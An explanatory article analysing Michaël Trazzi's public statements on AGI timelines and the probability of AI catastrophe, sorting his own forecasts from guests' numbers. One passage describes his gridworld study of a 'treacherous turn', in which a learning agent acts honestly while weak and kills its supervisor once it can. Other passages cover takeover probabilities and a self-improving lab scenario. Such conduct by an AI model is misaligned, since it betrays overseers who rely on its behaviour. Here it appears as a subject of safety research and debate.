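# Michaël Trazzi's public views on AGI timelines and the probability of AI catastrophe

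## Who is Michaël Trazzi, and which statements count as his own forecasts?

Michaël Trazzi is a French podcast host and film-maker who used to do research in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm. Since September 2025 he has organised protests against the race among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). His public record on AI goes back to at least 2018 and includes blog posts, long interviews, jokes on Twitter (now X) and protest statements. How soon AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe come up throughout. Much of the material that seems to give Trazzi's own forecasts actually reports someone else's, or isn't anyone's actual forecast.

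Trazzi comes from Saint-Cloud, near Paris, and was 29 when Business Insider published *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), an essay based on a conversation with him. He studied computer science and AI in Paris and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre for large-scale threats to humanity. In *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (2018), Trazzi simulated the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its overseers once they can no longer stop it. He built a small video game where a learning agent collects hearts while a Shopkeeper supervises. The agent can earn hearts honestly, by putting a crystal in a hole, or kill the Shopkeeper and take them from a machine. For the first 100 steps of each round, its bow kills the Shopkeeper only half the time, and a failed shot loses it ten points.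 For the last 100 steps, it has a stronger bow that always works. After about 2,000 rounds of trial and error, the agent worked honestly in the first half and killed the Shopkeeper in the second. Trazzi conceded that it had neither modelled its supervisor nor concealed any intentions, and wrote that judging how likely such a turn was would take richer simulations. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended his method to agents that learn with neural networks.

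In 2021 Trazzi started The Inside View, a podcast of long interviews about AI risk, and he later made short films, videos for TikTok and YouTube, and a documentary on AI policy. His protests began with a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and marches followed. He also filmed the protests. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) offered a 22-minute documentary in reply to a critic who had doubted that the strike would do any good.

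### When, and how likely

Trazzi writes in *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* that AGI usually means AI that can perform "any economically valuable task a human can". Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it can do everything a person can. A timeline is someone's estimate of when one of these will arrive. The most useful timelines give probabilities for different dates, and the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%.

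The choice of milestone can move a timeline by decades. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. He defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up its AI ones. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI has a median of roughly 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, but for growth of more than 5% in US GDP. The gap comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from the difference between the two events, and we can't tell how much comes from each without knowing what each man thinks about the other's milestone. Both forecasts include an event, a date and a probability, and Trazzi has seldom stated all three together in public.

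P(doom) is informal shorthand for a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Estimates vary widely, even among people who worry about the subject. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. The estimates don't all address the same question. Holden Karnofsky's 50%, for instance, is for "a somewhat related question".

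Often the difference comes from an unstated condition. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another, such as the chance of catastrophe if somebody built AGI today. That chance can be much higher than the same person's overall p(doom), since the world may have years to prepare. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, put the overall chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, and the chance if nobody tries to prevent it at about 50%.

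Timelines and p(doom) are related, but neither fixes the other. Leaving aside disasters from weaker systems, the arithmetic is:

P(catastrophe from AGI by year T) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given AGI by T)

Readers can't infer Trazzi's p(doom) from a remark that AGI is close, or his timeline from a remark that AI is dangerous. Suppose one person gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and, if it does, a 10% chance of catastrophe by then, while another gives 10% and 60%. Both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 6%, but they disagree about how soon AGI is likely to arrive and how dangerous it would be. In *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 interview on The Inside View, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach thought it almost inevitable that somebody would assemble AGI from existing components, but he also thought a good outcome likely.

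### Whose number is it?

The podcast's name is a forecasting term. On its About page, Trazzi quotes a definition in which taking the inside view means predicting from an understanding of the details of a problem, while taking the outside view means predicting from how similar past situations turned out. To forecast AGI, someone might take the inside view by considering computing power, data and the weaknesses of current models, or the outside view by considering how long other long-promised technologies took to arrive. Trazzi's stated goal was to create a place where "people discuss their inside views about existential risk from ...".

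In a May 2021 comment, Trazzi wrote that he was less interested in forecasting timelines for its own sake than in why people hold their views. This helps explain why he rarely gives his own numbers. An interviewer who wants to understand people's reasons will ask guests for their probabilities so that he can question them, but he has little reason to offer his own.

A statement counts as Trazzi's forecast if he makes it in his own voice, about the real future, and means it as a claim. It does not need to include a number. For example, he told Bach that they disagreed about the probability of a good future by default and about when AGI would come. He directly stated his position relative to Bach's, but gave no percentage or year. The odds he gave later in the same conversation, inside an analogy about bacteria, are harder to classify because they mix a claim about AI with a thought experiment.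 The Business Insider essay is an "as-told-to" text, which the outlet edited for length and clarity. The opinions in it are his, but an editor may have chosen some of the words, so it is weaker evidence for arguments that depend on exact wording.

His questions as a host are much weaker evidence. Over the course of the Bach interview he asked his guest to imagine that AGI would arrive on 1 January 2028, asked how Bach would feel about AGI in 20 years, and at another point put it at "five, three, 10 years, whatever you want". As forecasts these would contradict one another. As questions they make sense, since Trazzi was trying to find out what Bach would do under different assumptions, and the last one openly leaves the date to Bach. The same goes for his asking whether a 90% or a 99% chance of survival would be enough to go ahead with AGI. That is a question about how much risk to accept,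 and it tells us nothing about how much Trazzi thinks there is. (The speaker labels in the transcript also slip now and then: one answer that is plainly Bach's sits in the middle of a turn under Trazzi's name. A surprising line is worth checking against the recording.)

Guests' numbers are easy to misattribute to Trazzi because they circulate under his podcast's name. In his episode list, Trazzi (2024) includes a conversation with Curtis Huebner, head of alignment at the open research group EleutherAI, under headings that give a 90% probability of doom and a median for AGI of around 2028. Both figures are Huebner's. Trazzi did not necessarily agree with the guests he invited, and he sometimes said so. When he introduced Breandan Considine, a doctoral student much more relaxed about AI risk, he said he disagreed with many of Considine's assumptions. In *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical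 of existential risk*, a write-up of a similar interview, he said he wanted to learn which arguments researchers outside the AI safety community accept, and what would change their minds. He added in the comments that sceptics had shown him where the arguments for worry might be wrong or overconfident.

The same episode list includes a debate prompt that is harder to classify, from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference: "existential risk from AI greater than 10% change my mind". Trazzi does not attribute the 10% to anyone, although by convention the person holding such a sign believes the statement on it. Alan Chan, a friend of the podcast, conducted the interview that Trazzi lists in connection with the prompt. The sign was meant to start arguments, and even if the prompt is read as Trazzi's own view, it gives only a lower bound.

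Trazzi opened his protest in front of DeepMind with a statement saying he was there "because we are in an emergency" (reproduced in Remmelt, 2025, *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*). There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but we can't infer a probability or a timeline from that phrase. A person could call the situation an emergency at a 5% or a 90% risk of extinction, and with two years left or fifteen.

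### Two examples: a chart and a meme

In the spring of 2023 Christiano published a set of estimates about how AI might go wrong, and Trazzi drew them as a diagram in which streams of probability branch towards different futures. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, shared the picture under the heading "Michael Trazzi's Probability Flow Diagram". Anyone who meets it there could easily take the 22% for an AI takeover as Trazzi's p(doom). The numbers behind the diagram are Christiano's, and by "powerful AI" he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete:

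| Outcome | Christiano's estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% additional extinction risk, 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia |

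The table also shows why Christiano has no single p(doom). He could reasonably give 20%, 22% or 46%, and he warned that his figures changed from day to day and should be treated as having about half a significant figure.

Trazzi mostly contributed the diagram's design. Young suspected that the individual flows were guesses based on Christiano's figures, since the totals don't fully determine how the branches connect. If so, the diagram includes some of Trazzi's judgement, but only about what Christiano believes. Trazzi also made a podcast episode about the same estimates with Robert Miles, who is known for his videos explaining AI safety. Explaining the estimates carefully twice suggests that Trazzi thought they were worth knowing, but he could still have thought 22% was far too low or too high.

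The second example is a joke that spread much further than he expected. Around 2022, Trazzi posted an "AGI political compass", a parody of the charts that sort people by political opinion. It placed well-known figures in AI on two axes, according to whether they thought AGI would be good and whether they thought it would come soon. He told Bach in 2023 that "AGI good" meant good outcomes by default and "AGI soon" meant arrival "in the next five, ten years".

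That phrase only defines an axis of the chart, though out of context it could be mistaken for a timeline of Trazzi's own, which much of his record lacks. He placed a name on the "soon" side if he guessed that the person expected AGI within the window. The placement doesn't show whether he expected it himself, just as drawing a "good" side doesn't show that he was optimistic.

Trazzi told Bach that he had made the chart in a few hours and that most of his guesses about where to place people were wrong. He had put Bach near Yudkowsky, among the pessimists, after hearing him for perhaps an hour on another podcast. Bach objected that he belonged somewhere between the physicist Michael Nielsen and the pseudonymous Twitter personality Roon, and had replied to the original post by calling himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good". Trazzi responded with a larger six-by-six grid, which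 put Bach in an extreme corner that Trazzi said was for people he did not really understand, and then with another chart that gave Bach his own axis for caring about artificial sentience.

Trazzi was probably thinking of the first compass when he wrote, in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, that he had learned a lot by "(mostly incorrectly)" assessing other people's views on alignment and timelines. He credited Cunningham's law, the internet adage that the quickest way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one, because the corrections taught him what the optimists actually thought.

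## How soon did he expect AGI, and by what route, before his protests?

Trazzi seems never to have given a year or a median for AGI before he began protesting in September 2025. He wrote much more about the route, in which AI tools speed up the people who build AI, those people build better tools, and the process eventually moves fast enough to surprise everyone outside the company where it is happening. In comments from January 2020, he was already discussing gradual self-improvement and a possible "AGI Cold War". The numbers he gave over the next two years were mostly parameter counts and percentages of code, with very few dates.

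### What would GPT-4 be unable to do?

In April 2021, Trazzi started a thread on the forum LessWrong called *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* OpenAI's largest language model at the time was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. One reader objected that GPT-4 was vaporware and could do whatever you imagined. Trazzi replied that, to count, a model had to appear on OpenAI's website before the end of 2022 with "GPT" in its name, and it had to be an iteration on GPT-3 with at least ten times as many parameters.

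These were terms for settling bets, and he didn't say how likely he thought such a release was. No model clearly met them. ChatGPT came out in time, in November 2022, but OpenAI never said that the model behind it was ten times the size of GPT-3. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI did not publish its size. The news site Semafor reported one trillion parameters, less than the 1.75 trillion that would be ten times GPT-3, but a commenter on *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* thought Semafor's figure unlikely.

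The most detailed forecast in the thread concerns multiplication. A reader said they would be surprised if GPT-4 could multiply five- or six-digit numbers with more than 90% accuracy, and Trazzi estimated how big a model would need to be. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about 10% of two-digit multiplications right and the full version about 30%, so he assumed that every enlargement of that size (about 13.5-fold) would triple accuracy. For longer numbers he borrowed a ratio from subtraction, where GPT-3 lost 90% of its accuracy between two digits and five. On that ratio, a model with a perfect score on two-digit multiplication would get about 10% on five-digit multiplication. Filling in the steps gives roughly this:

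| Enlargements after GPT-3 | Parameters | Two-digit accuracy | Five-digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 billion | 30% | 3% |
| 1 | 2.4 trillion | 90–100% | about 10% |
| 2 | 32 trillion | near 100% | about 30% |
| 3 | 427 trillion | near 100% | about 90% |

The last parameter count is 175 billion × (175/13)³, which Trazzi gave as about 400 trillion. The arithmetic is fine, but the assumptions are much weaker, since the tripling rests on two data points and can't continue past 100%. Subtraction is also a poor guide to multiplication. Subtracting one five-digit number from another takes five single-digit steps plus borrowing, while multiplying them by the school method takes 25 single-digit products before any addition. Other readers noted that GPT-3 splits text into chunks, which often hides the individual digits from the model, and one pointed out that developers could easily generate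 correct multiplications to train on. *gpt-4 prediction*, an essay from the months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, objects more generally that the order in which abilities appear as models grow is hard to predict, and that GPT-3 needed more scale for simple arithmetic than for skilled translation.

Trazzi was right that GPT-4 would still be unreliable at long multiplication when it had to answer directly, but wrong about what it would take to fix this. Models learned to write out the intermediate steps or call a calculator, and nobody is known to have trained a model with close to 400 trillion parameters.

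He also offered some small bets, including a dollar at even odds that GPT-7 would do the multiplication needed for a tax return with 90% accuracy. His own estimate implied that GPT-6 would be enough, if each new model was one enlargement, so the bet allowed one extra generation. OpenAI has not released GPT-7, but models have been able to do this for a long time. His second bet was that GPT-4 would win 99% of 1,000 games of Go against a program that plays random moves. He chose it as a claim he was less than 80% sure of but would still back with $100 at 2:1. If he meant to risk two dollars for every dollar he could win, his confidence was between 67% and 80%.

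One of Trazzi's readers predicted that GPT-4 would fail more than half of the end-of-chapter questions in a school science textbook. Trazzi was more optimistic, and saw no reason why a neural network couldn't learn to recognise a problem about force and multiply mass by acceleration. GPT-4 later handled questions like these well. But the thread doesn't contain an AGI timeline, because he put no dates on the models after GPT-4 and didn't say which of them, if any, would amount to AGI.

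### People and their tools as one system

A year later Trazzi set out the route in detail in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, was then less than a year old and ran on an OpenAI model called Codex. Trazzi must have written the essay in the spring of 2022, because it cites DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which appeared that March, and a comment of 17 May links to the essay. He later called it a "2021 post".

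Trazzi was responding to a debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expected "foom", in which an AI improves itself without human help and far surpasses everyone almost at once, while others expected a slow takeoff over years or decades. Trazzi thought both sides had focused too much on whether an AI could do this alone. He proposed considering a moderate takeoff, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* for one that lasts months or years. In Trazzi's version, humans take part the whole time, and the developers and their AI together form the system that improves itself.

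He also counted takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom, who measures it from AGI to superintelligence. Trazzi started from the first "AI helping humans with AI", which he expected to come before AGI. One example was a future GPT that could take a developer's description of a problem and suggest a technique from the research literature that solves it more than half the time. Another was a tool like Copilot that made machine-learning engineers substantially more productive, perhaps with engineers accepting its suggestions 100 times as often as they did then. When a reader replied that people had always used AI to improve AI, Trazzi agreed, and said his threshold was the point at which most developers use such tools daily and gain a lot from them.

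Trazzi then compared how much three systems need from outside: humanity with all its resources, everyone working on code generation with their tools, and the employees of one lab using the current Copilot to build the next one. The first is fully closed, because nothing lies outside it, but studying it amounts to studying the world economy. The lab interested him most. Its product directly speeds up work on its next product, so it could improve exponentially in "complete stealth mode". He admitted that the lab would still need outside research, but he expected that to matter less as the tool learned from records of how its users fixed their problems.

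From there he saw two ways this could go. A lab might keep its best tool to itself, gain a couple of months on its competitors, and use the tool to widen the lead. If an AI in that lab could eventually improve itself unaided, outsiders would see a sudden jump where insiders had seen months of steady progress. Alternatively, the tool might be released, copied or leaked, and many companies would then run the same loop in a race decided mostly by engineering. Trazzi couldn't say which was more likely. Fast progress leaves little time for leaks, but exciting results encourage employees to talk and rivals to invest.

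He illustrated the loop with a deliberately modest example. Suppose Copilot correctly completes 1% of lines, so that developers work about 1% faster. They then build the next Copilot 1.01 times as fast, it completes somewhat more lines, and so on. It helps to write down how long each new version takes:

time for version n = T × (c/s)ⁿ

Here T is the time the first version took, s is how much faster each version makes the developers, and c is how much more work each version needs than the last. If the work stays the same (c = 1) and s is 1.01, a version that would have taken a year takes about 361 days, and the pace doubles only after 70 versions, which is too slow to call a takeoff. If s is 1.5, the pace more than doubles in two versions. So the argument depends on the gain per version growing well beyond 1%, which Trazzi doesn't derive from the example. He expected larger gains once models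 could give a different kind of help, such as debugging high-level problems or suggesting a better design for a neural network.

He acknowledged that Copilot completes the easiest lines of code, that it mostly helped beginners with an unfamiliar language or library, and that much machine-learning work isn't coding. He thought web programmers using Copilot might partly make up for these limits by helping the economy grow and so increasing investment in AI.

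Trazzi spends only a few sentences on the final stretch, from a very useful tool to foom. The company asks its AI increasingly open questions, including how to make money in financial markets and what strategy to follow, and within months earns extraordinary sums and reinvests them. Then somebody adds planning, and the AI "might just Foom" by rewriting its own code. These are all large claims, and he offers less support for them than for the early part of the loop.

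### Two reasons it might stall

Although the essay's title suggests shorter timelines, Trazzi ended with reasons why code generation might plateau. He took them from a talk by Jared Kaplan, a physicist who helped develop scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more parameters, data and computing power.

One obstacle is a shortage of data. Without duplicates, GitHub held about 50 billion tokens of Python code (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads), while GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla paper made the shortage look worse by showing that developers should increase data about as fast as model size to make the best use of their computing power. Trazzi thought developers might overcome the shortage by altering existing code to make more examples, or by having models apply what they had learned from other kinds of text.

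The other is that errors compound. If a model has a fixed probability e of getting each token wrong, its chance of writing an n-token program without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand tokens, a 100-token program comes out right about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token program 37%, and a 5,000-token program less than 1%. Kaplan suggested that models might have to keep fixing bad code until it works, as people do. Coding agents have since overcome much of the problem this way, by running their programs, reading the error messages and trying again.

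In his conclusion Trazzi wrote that scaling laws, as people then understood them, implied that both limits would soon take effect. He was less concerned about limits in the comments, where he listed four possible causes of diminishing returns: scaling laws breaking down for code, too little data, too little investment, and hardware bottlenecks. He said he had seen evidence only for the data problem, and that it seemed solvable. So he probably expected the loop to continue, but he didn't give a probability.

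### What readers objected to

One commenter objected that the loop speeds up only if the next Copilot takes less than 1.01 times as much work to develop as the last one, and that in most programming, further improvements get harder. In the formula above, this means c must be smaller than s. If each version takes 5% more work while developers get only 1% faster, the time per version grows, and after ten versions a one-year project takes nearly 18 months.

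Trazzi gave three reasons to think costs wouldn't rise that way. First, a more useful tool attracts more users, whose behaviour provides more data. Second, he wrote that scaling laws show no diminishing returns and that most development time goes into infrastructure, data collection and training. Third, impressive results attract more researchers, whose published work everyone can use. The commenter asked why the same wouldn't apply to compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), which have helped people write better compilers for decades without any explosion. Trazzi replied that compilers don't learn from data and that adding computing power alone doesn't improve them.

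That answers the compiler comparison fairly well, but the three reasons are less convincing for the scenario he cared about most. A lab that hides its tool gets no data from outside users. Trazzi acknowledged that it also doesn't stimulate published research by impressing people. The claim about scaling laws is doubtful too. A chess calculation in the GPT-4 thread uses one of these laws, in which a model's error falls with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.076. The trend is smooth, but each halving of the error takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

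Another reader accepted that AI was speeding up AI development but drew the opposite conclusion about takeoff. Their comment, *If I observe AIHHAI does this update my priors towards Fast/Slow Takeoff?* (AIHHAI is Trazzi's abbreviation for AI helping humans with AI), gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff. The first is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow part of a process limits the speed of the whole, however fast the rest gets. If coding is half of a developer's job, a tool that does all of it instantly only doubles the developer's output. The second is that the original case for foom needs a threshold, at about human intelligence, above which machines start improving machines. Copilot was already helping while far below human intelligence, which suggests that no such threshold exists.

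A reader suggested in reply that the threshold might simply lie further ahead. Trazzi conceded that, if the choice was between foom without much AI progress beforehand and continuous progress, seeing continuous progress should make him think the second more likely. He thought the crucial question was how easily AI could substitute for human labour. His intuition was that big companies lacked machine-learning talent more than money. If so, even partial substitutes for researchers would speed up progress a lot. The reader agreed that companies had money to spare, estimating that GPT-3 had cost about $10 million and that businesses could spend 100 to 1,000 times as much.

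A commenter pointed out that a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services" had already described people and AI products improving together as one research system, with no single self-improving agent. Trazzi asked which sections to read, and seems to have arrived at the idea independently. He added a focus on a single lab and on how its progress would look from outside.

### The loop at Anthropic

Some evidence on the mechanism came in December 2025 from Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He wrote that he had merged 259 pull requests (sets of code changes) in thirty days and that Claude Code had written every line, including those for Claude Code itself. This resembles Trazzi's third system, in which a lab's employees use the current tool to build the next one.

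Trazzi quoted Cherny in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a post he wrote after his protests began. He pointed out that Cherny had an incentive to promote Claude Code, and that many of the changes might be only a few lines long. A commenter made the more basic objection that a better coding agent doesn't by itself improve the language model it runs on.

Cherny's figures also don't show how much faster Anthropic's research was going, or whether each new version would bring a larger gain than the last. Claude Code was available to the public, and OpenAI and others were building coding agents too, so in this respect events look more like Trazzi's second case, the public race, than the hidden lead.

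Other writers have since described much the same process but disagree about where it leads. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says few people now find an overnight foom plausible, but considers a leap over some months possible. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher also describes thousands of researchers and AI systems working together in a gradual loop. He thinks it probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he takes the possibility seriously enough to want a moratorium on superintelligence. So accepting the loop doesn't commit Trazzi, or anyone else, to a short timeline.

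### The nearest he came to a date

The first paragraph of Trazzi's Copilot essay quotes a prediction that AI would match or beat humans at every task, taken one at a time, in "5-10 years". He links to the source without naming the writer, and uses the quotation to raise the question of what would happen next. He doesn't endorse the range, so it can't count as his forecast.

Trazzi himself expected "some impressive release" of Copilot or Codex during 2022 that most engineers would want to use. He thought it might be the first AI to help humans with AI in his sense, though that would probably take another iteration or two. He based his prediction partly on a summary of a September 2021 question-and-answer session in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said that Codex was less than a year from having a huge impact on developers. GitHub opened Copilot to the general public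 in June 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. Whether either was the release he had in mind is open to interpretation.

The essay doesn't show that Trazzi expected superintelligence by the middle of the decade, even though adding this to the "months or years" of a moderate takeoff would give that date. He presented the moderate takeoff as a useful scenario without saying how likely it was, and he warned in the same essay that data and program length might soon hold back code generation.

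In October 2022 he recorded an episode of The Inside View about short timelines with Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance. The choice of subject shows that Trazzi wanted to hear the case for AGI arriving soon, but not when he expected it himself. Neither the political compass nor the Bach interview includes his estimate.

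## How likely did he say catastrophe was, before his protests?

Trazzi's first known attempt to say how much AI worried him was a comparison he made on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He posted it in a late November thread called *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). The person who started the thread asked how much money it was worth spending to cut existential risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, and was comfortable with about $100 million. Someone then asked how much the field's perhaps 100 researchers had reduced the risk between them, since that would give a rough value for each researcher.

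Trazzi suggested subtracting the risk in our world from the risk in a world without the research community. For our world he used about one in six, "if we stick to The Precipice's estimate". That figure, from Toby Ord's book, covers all existential risks over the next century, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Trazzi then imagined that the community had vanished along with everything it had ever produced. He wrote that he would be "at least twice as worried about AI risk", and that he was unsure how much the other risks would change.

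This gives a ratio and no level. Someone who put the risk from AI at 2% could say it, and so could someone who put it at 40%. The level matters a lot for the question in the thread. Ord's separate estimate for AI is one in ten, and if that would double without the researchers, they have removed ten percentage points of risk, worth $100 billion at the price above. Starting from 2%, they have removed two points, worth $20 billion. (Even this stretches the price, which was meant for the next bit of spending and not for everything the field had done.)

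Read very literally, the comment implies a probability of catastrophe of 50% or lower, because a probability above 50% can't double without exceeding 100%. But this reading treats "worried" as a measure of probability, and people don't usually use the word that way.

### The bacteria and the button

Trazzi gave his only explicit odds in an interview with Joscha Bach on The Inside View, recorded in the summer of 2023. Bach had recently debated AI risk with Connor Leahy, an earlier guest on the podcast. Trazzi wanted to continue that debate at greater length, and he and Bach talked for about three hours.

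Trazzi asked whether Bach would let his wife and children die if a thousand AGIs with much richer experiences came into existence. Bach replied that AGI could be a step like photosynthesis. Before photosynthesis, he said, there was far less life on Earth and none of it was very complex. A bacterium clever enough to see some of its neighbours experimenting with photosynthesis might want to delay them for a few billion years, because the change would displace a lot of existing life. But without the change there would be no animals or people.

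Trazzi called this a great analogy and said that when he pictured himself as the bacterium, he had at one point wanted to go ahead. Then he objected that "there's maybe like a 1% chance today that it works by default", or maybe 10%. He didn't think the bacteria would press a button that gave them a 10% chance of turning into the new kind of organism and a 90% chance that everyone died.

The 1% and 10% chances of success seem to be about AI in 2023. The 90% is about the button, and Trazzi got it by subtracting the higher chance of success from 100%. The lower one would have given 99%. The tenfold gap between two guesses in the same sentence suggests that he was conveying "very unlikely to go well" more than reporting an estimate he had worked out. The button also allows only two outcomes, while a real AGI project could fail without killing everyone.

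Trazzi's 90% is a conditional probability, since he specified "today" and "by default". It is a guess about what would happen if somebody built AGI in 2023 without further safety work, not an overall p(doom). He made the condition clearer a little later, when he said that "if we were to build AI today" there would be a very small chance of reaching the futures that he and Bach both wanted. He thought slowing down or making systems safer would improve that chance.

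For example, if there were a 30% chance of AGI by some date, and a 90% chance of catastrophe by then if it arrived, the overall chance would be 27%. Trazzi gave neither the 30% nor the 27%. The calculation assumes that AGI would be as dangerous on arrival as it would have been in 2023. If safety work in the meantime reduced the 90% to 40%, the overall chance would be 12%.

Trazzi's 90% figure from the interview can't be combined with his forum comment that safety work halves the risk to get an overall estimate of about 45%. The two remarks are well over a year apart, and in the comment he imagined erasing all past safety research, whereas developers building AGI "today" would still have the research done by 2023.

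Under his 2022 interview with the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Trazzi called the probabilities given in it "armchair forecasting" and asked readers not to quote them, because he wanted guests to be able to share intuitions without being extra careful. His own odds, which he improvised in reply to a story about bacteria, deserve at least as much caution.

### Would waiting help?

Bach could have accepted Trazzi's odds and still pressed the button. If a bacterium cares about the total value of the future, a 10% chance of success is worth taking whenever the new world is more than ten times as valuable as the old one, and Bach's story was meant to show how much richer life became. Trazzi's better argument was that nobody has to choose between pressing now and never pressing. He also wanted a transhumanist future, in which people might upload their minds or redesign their bodies, and thought that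 going too fast would probably forfeit it. With a little algebra that neither man used, waiting is the better choice if

q₂ × (1 − d) > q₁

where q₁ is the chance of success now, q₂ is the chance after a delay, and d is the share of the future's expected value that the delay itself costs. If waiting raises the chance from 10% to 20%, it is worth it unless it costs more than half of that value. Trazzi and Bach disagreed about all three quantities.

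Bach was much more optimistic about q₁. He thought it possible that AGI would adversarially wipe out humanity, but "not super likely", and he called it extremely unlikely that people would destroy life on Earth and leave nothing behind. He reasoned that evolution mostly leads to more complexity, that complex systems tend to reduce friction, and that violence and suffering are kinds of friction. But when Trazzi asked whether AIs would make the right decisions by default, Bach said no. He compared current systems to golems, which carry out whatever script people put under their tongues, and worried that AIs might start out at war with one another and with humans before they could work out whether to cooperate. He thought the most important safety research was on conscious AI that could share purposes with people, and that almost nobody was doing it.

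Bach also doubted that q₂ would be higher than q₁. He asked whether Trazzi had ever seen anything get better because people delayed it. If governments had slowed down research on cars, he argued, cars would have arrived later and been worse. He said the internet became safer because lawmakers dealt with actual problems as they appeared, and that a regulator trying to prevent every harm in advance would have made it useless. He expected AI regulation to do similar damage, stopping useful AI without stopping dangerous AI. He cited European data protection law, whose most visible result, he said, was cookie banners.

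Trazzi gave nuclear war as a counterexample and cited a commander who, he said, had held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Bach answered that nobody had wanted a nuclear war, so there had been nothing to delay. I don't think Trazzi's example was good, since avoiding a war is different from postponing a technology.

Trazzi came closer to a real difficulty when he asked whether Bach meant that people should wait for bad things to happen before deciding what to ban. People can learn from car accidents because a crash leaves others alive to write the rules, but in Trazzi's version of the button, the first accident would leave no one to write them. Bach accepted that AI might be the first technology for which the usual approach failed, but said this would be somewhat surprising.

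Their largest disagreement was over d, the cost of waiting. Bach compared humanity to locusts in a swarm, breeding and eating faster than their surroundings can support. He doubted that technological civilisation would last many more decades, so if another "AI winter" (a long slump in funding and progress) came, people might never build AGI. He also pointed out that delay doesn't save the people now alive. He expected to die within about 30 years, and AGI at least offered a chance that he wouldn't. Trazzi agreed that death was sad and that AI might one day help people escape it. But he thought younger people, with more time ahead of them, might prefer to delay AGI by 30 or 40 years. He thought a hundred-year ban would be a bad outcome.

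### The main risk, and how to feel about it

Trazzi asked Bach, who expected a collapse, for the probability that half of the people alive at the time would die within 50 years for reasons unrelated to AI. Bach said he couldn't give a number because too many factors interact and predictions that far ahead are usually terrible. Trazzi replied that the claim that everyone dies by default needed much stronger arguments than the difficulty of dealing with climate change. He said that in his own head AI was "kind of the main factor" and the other risks were weaker, but this remark doesn't show how large he thought the AI risk was.

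Bach then argued that worrying is a choice, that people are responsible for their own emotions, and that frightening others is a way to control them. Trazzi answered that feelings should fit the facts. He wanted to feel fear if the world was dangerous, because people who see a danger are more likely to work on it. When Bach remarked that anybody could go outside and be crippled by a car, Trazzi asked how likely that was, and suggested one in a thousand or lower. He evidently thought AI was much more dangerous than that, but he didn't say by how much. He added that people can also use unfounded optimism to manipulate others, and that far more money was spent on advancing AI than on holding it back. He guessed that 0.1% to 1% of the world's AI spending went to safety.

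### Slowing down without stopping

Trazzi did not think anyone could stop AI completely. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, and Trazzi told Bach that this was probably not possible at the time. He distinguished whether people should slow AI down from whether they could, and thought some slowing was both possible and good. Bach had said a real halt would require a ban on computer chips above a certain size, and Trazzi said a limit like that could be good. He also wanted more work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), on detecting deception, and on using AI to help with safety research.

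Bach thought even a halt to new models might come too late, because somebody might be able to build AGI by connecting a hundred existing language models, each acting like one area of a brain. He also thought that if researchers abandoned large language models, they might find designs that needed much less data and computing power and would be harder to control.

Trazzi's alternative relied on the leading companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He compared open-source developers, China and newer companies to an approaching army of orcs from *The Lord of the Rings*, perhaps two or three years behind. If the leading companies used that lead to make their systems safe, "maybe that's enough to prepare". He was not enthusiastic about a few companies coordinating among themselves, but he thought it might be the best outcome available. Because he thought a few years of careful work might change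 the result, the 90% should not be treated as his overall forecast, for this reason as well.

His remarks on timing in the interview are vague. He said AI could pose an existential threat "in the near future". When Bach suggested asking AI whether to delay AI, Trazzi replied that by the time its advice was better than Bach's, there wouldn't be much time left. He also thought models might by 2025 be better at helping people do harm, for instance by designing new viruses. However, he noted that training costs could increase only a limited number of times before a single project took up around 1% of GDP.

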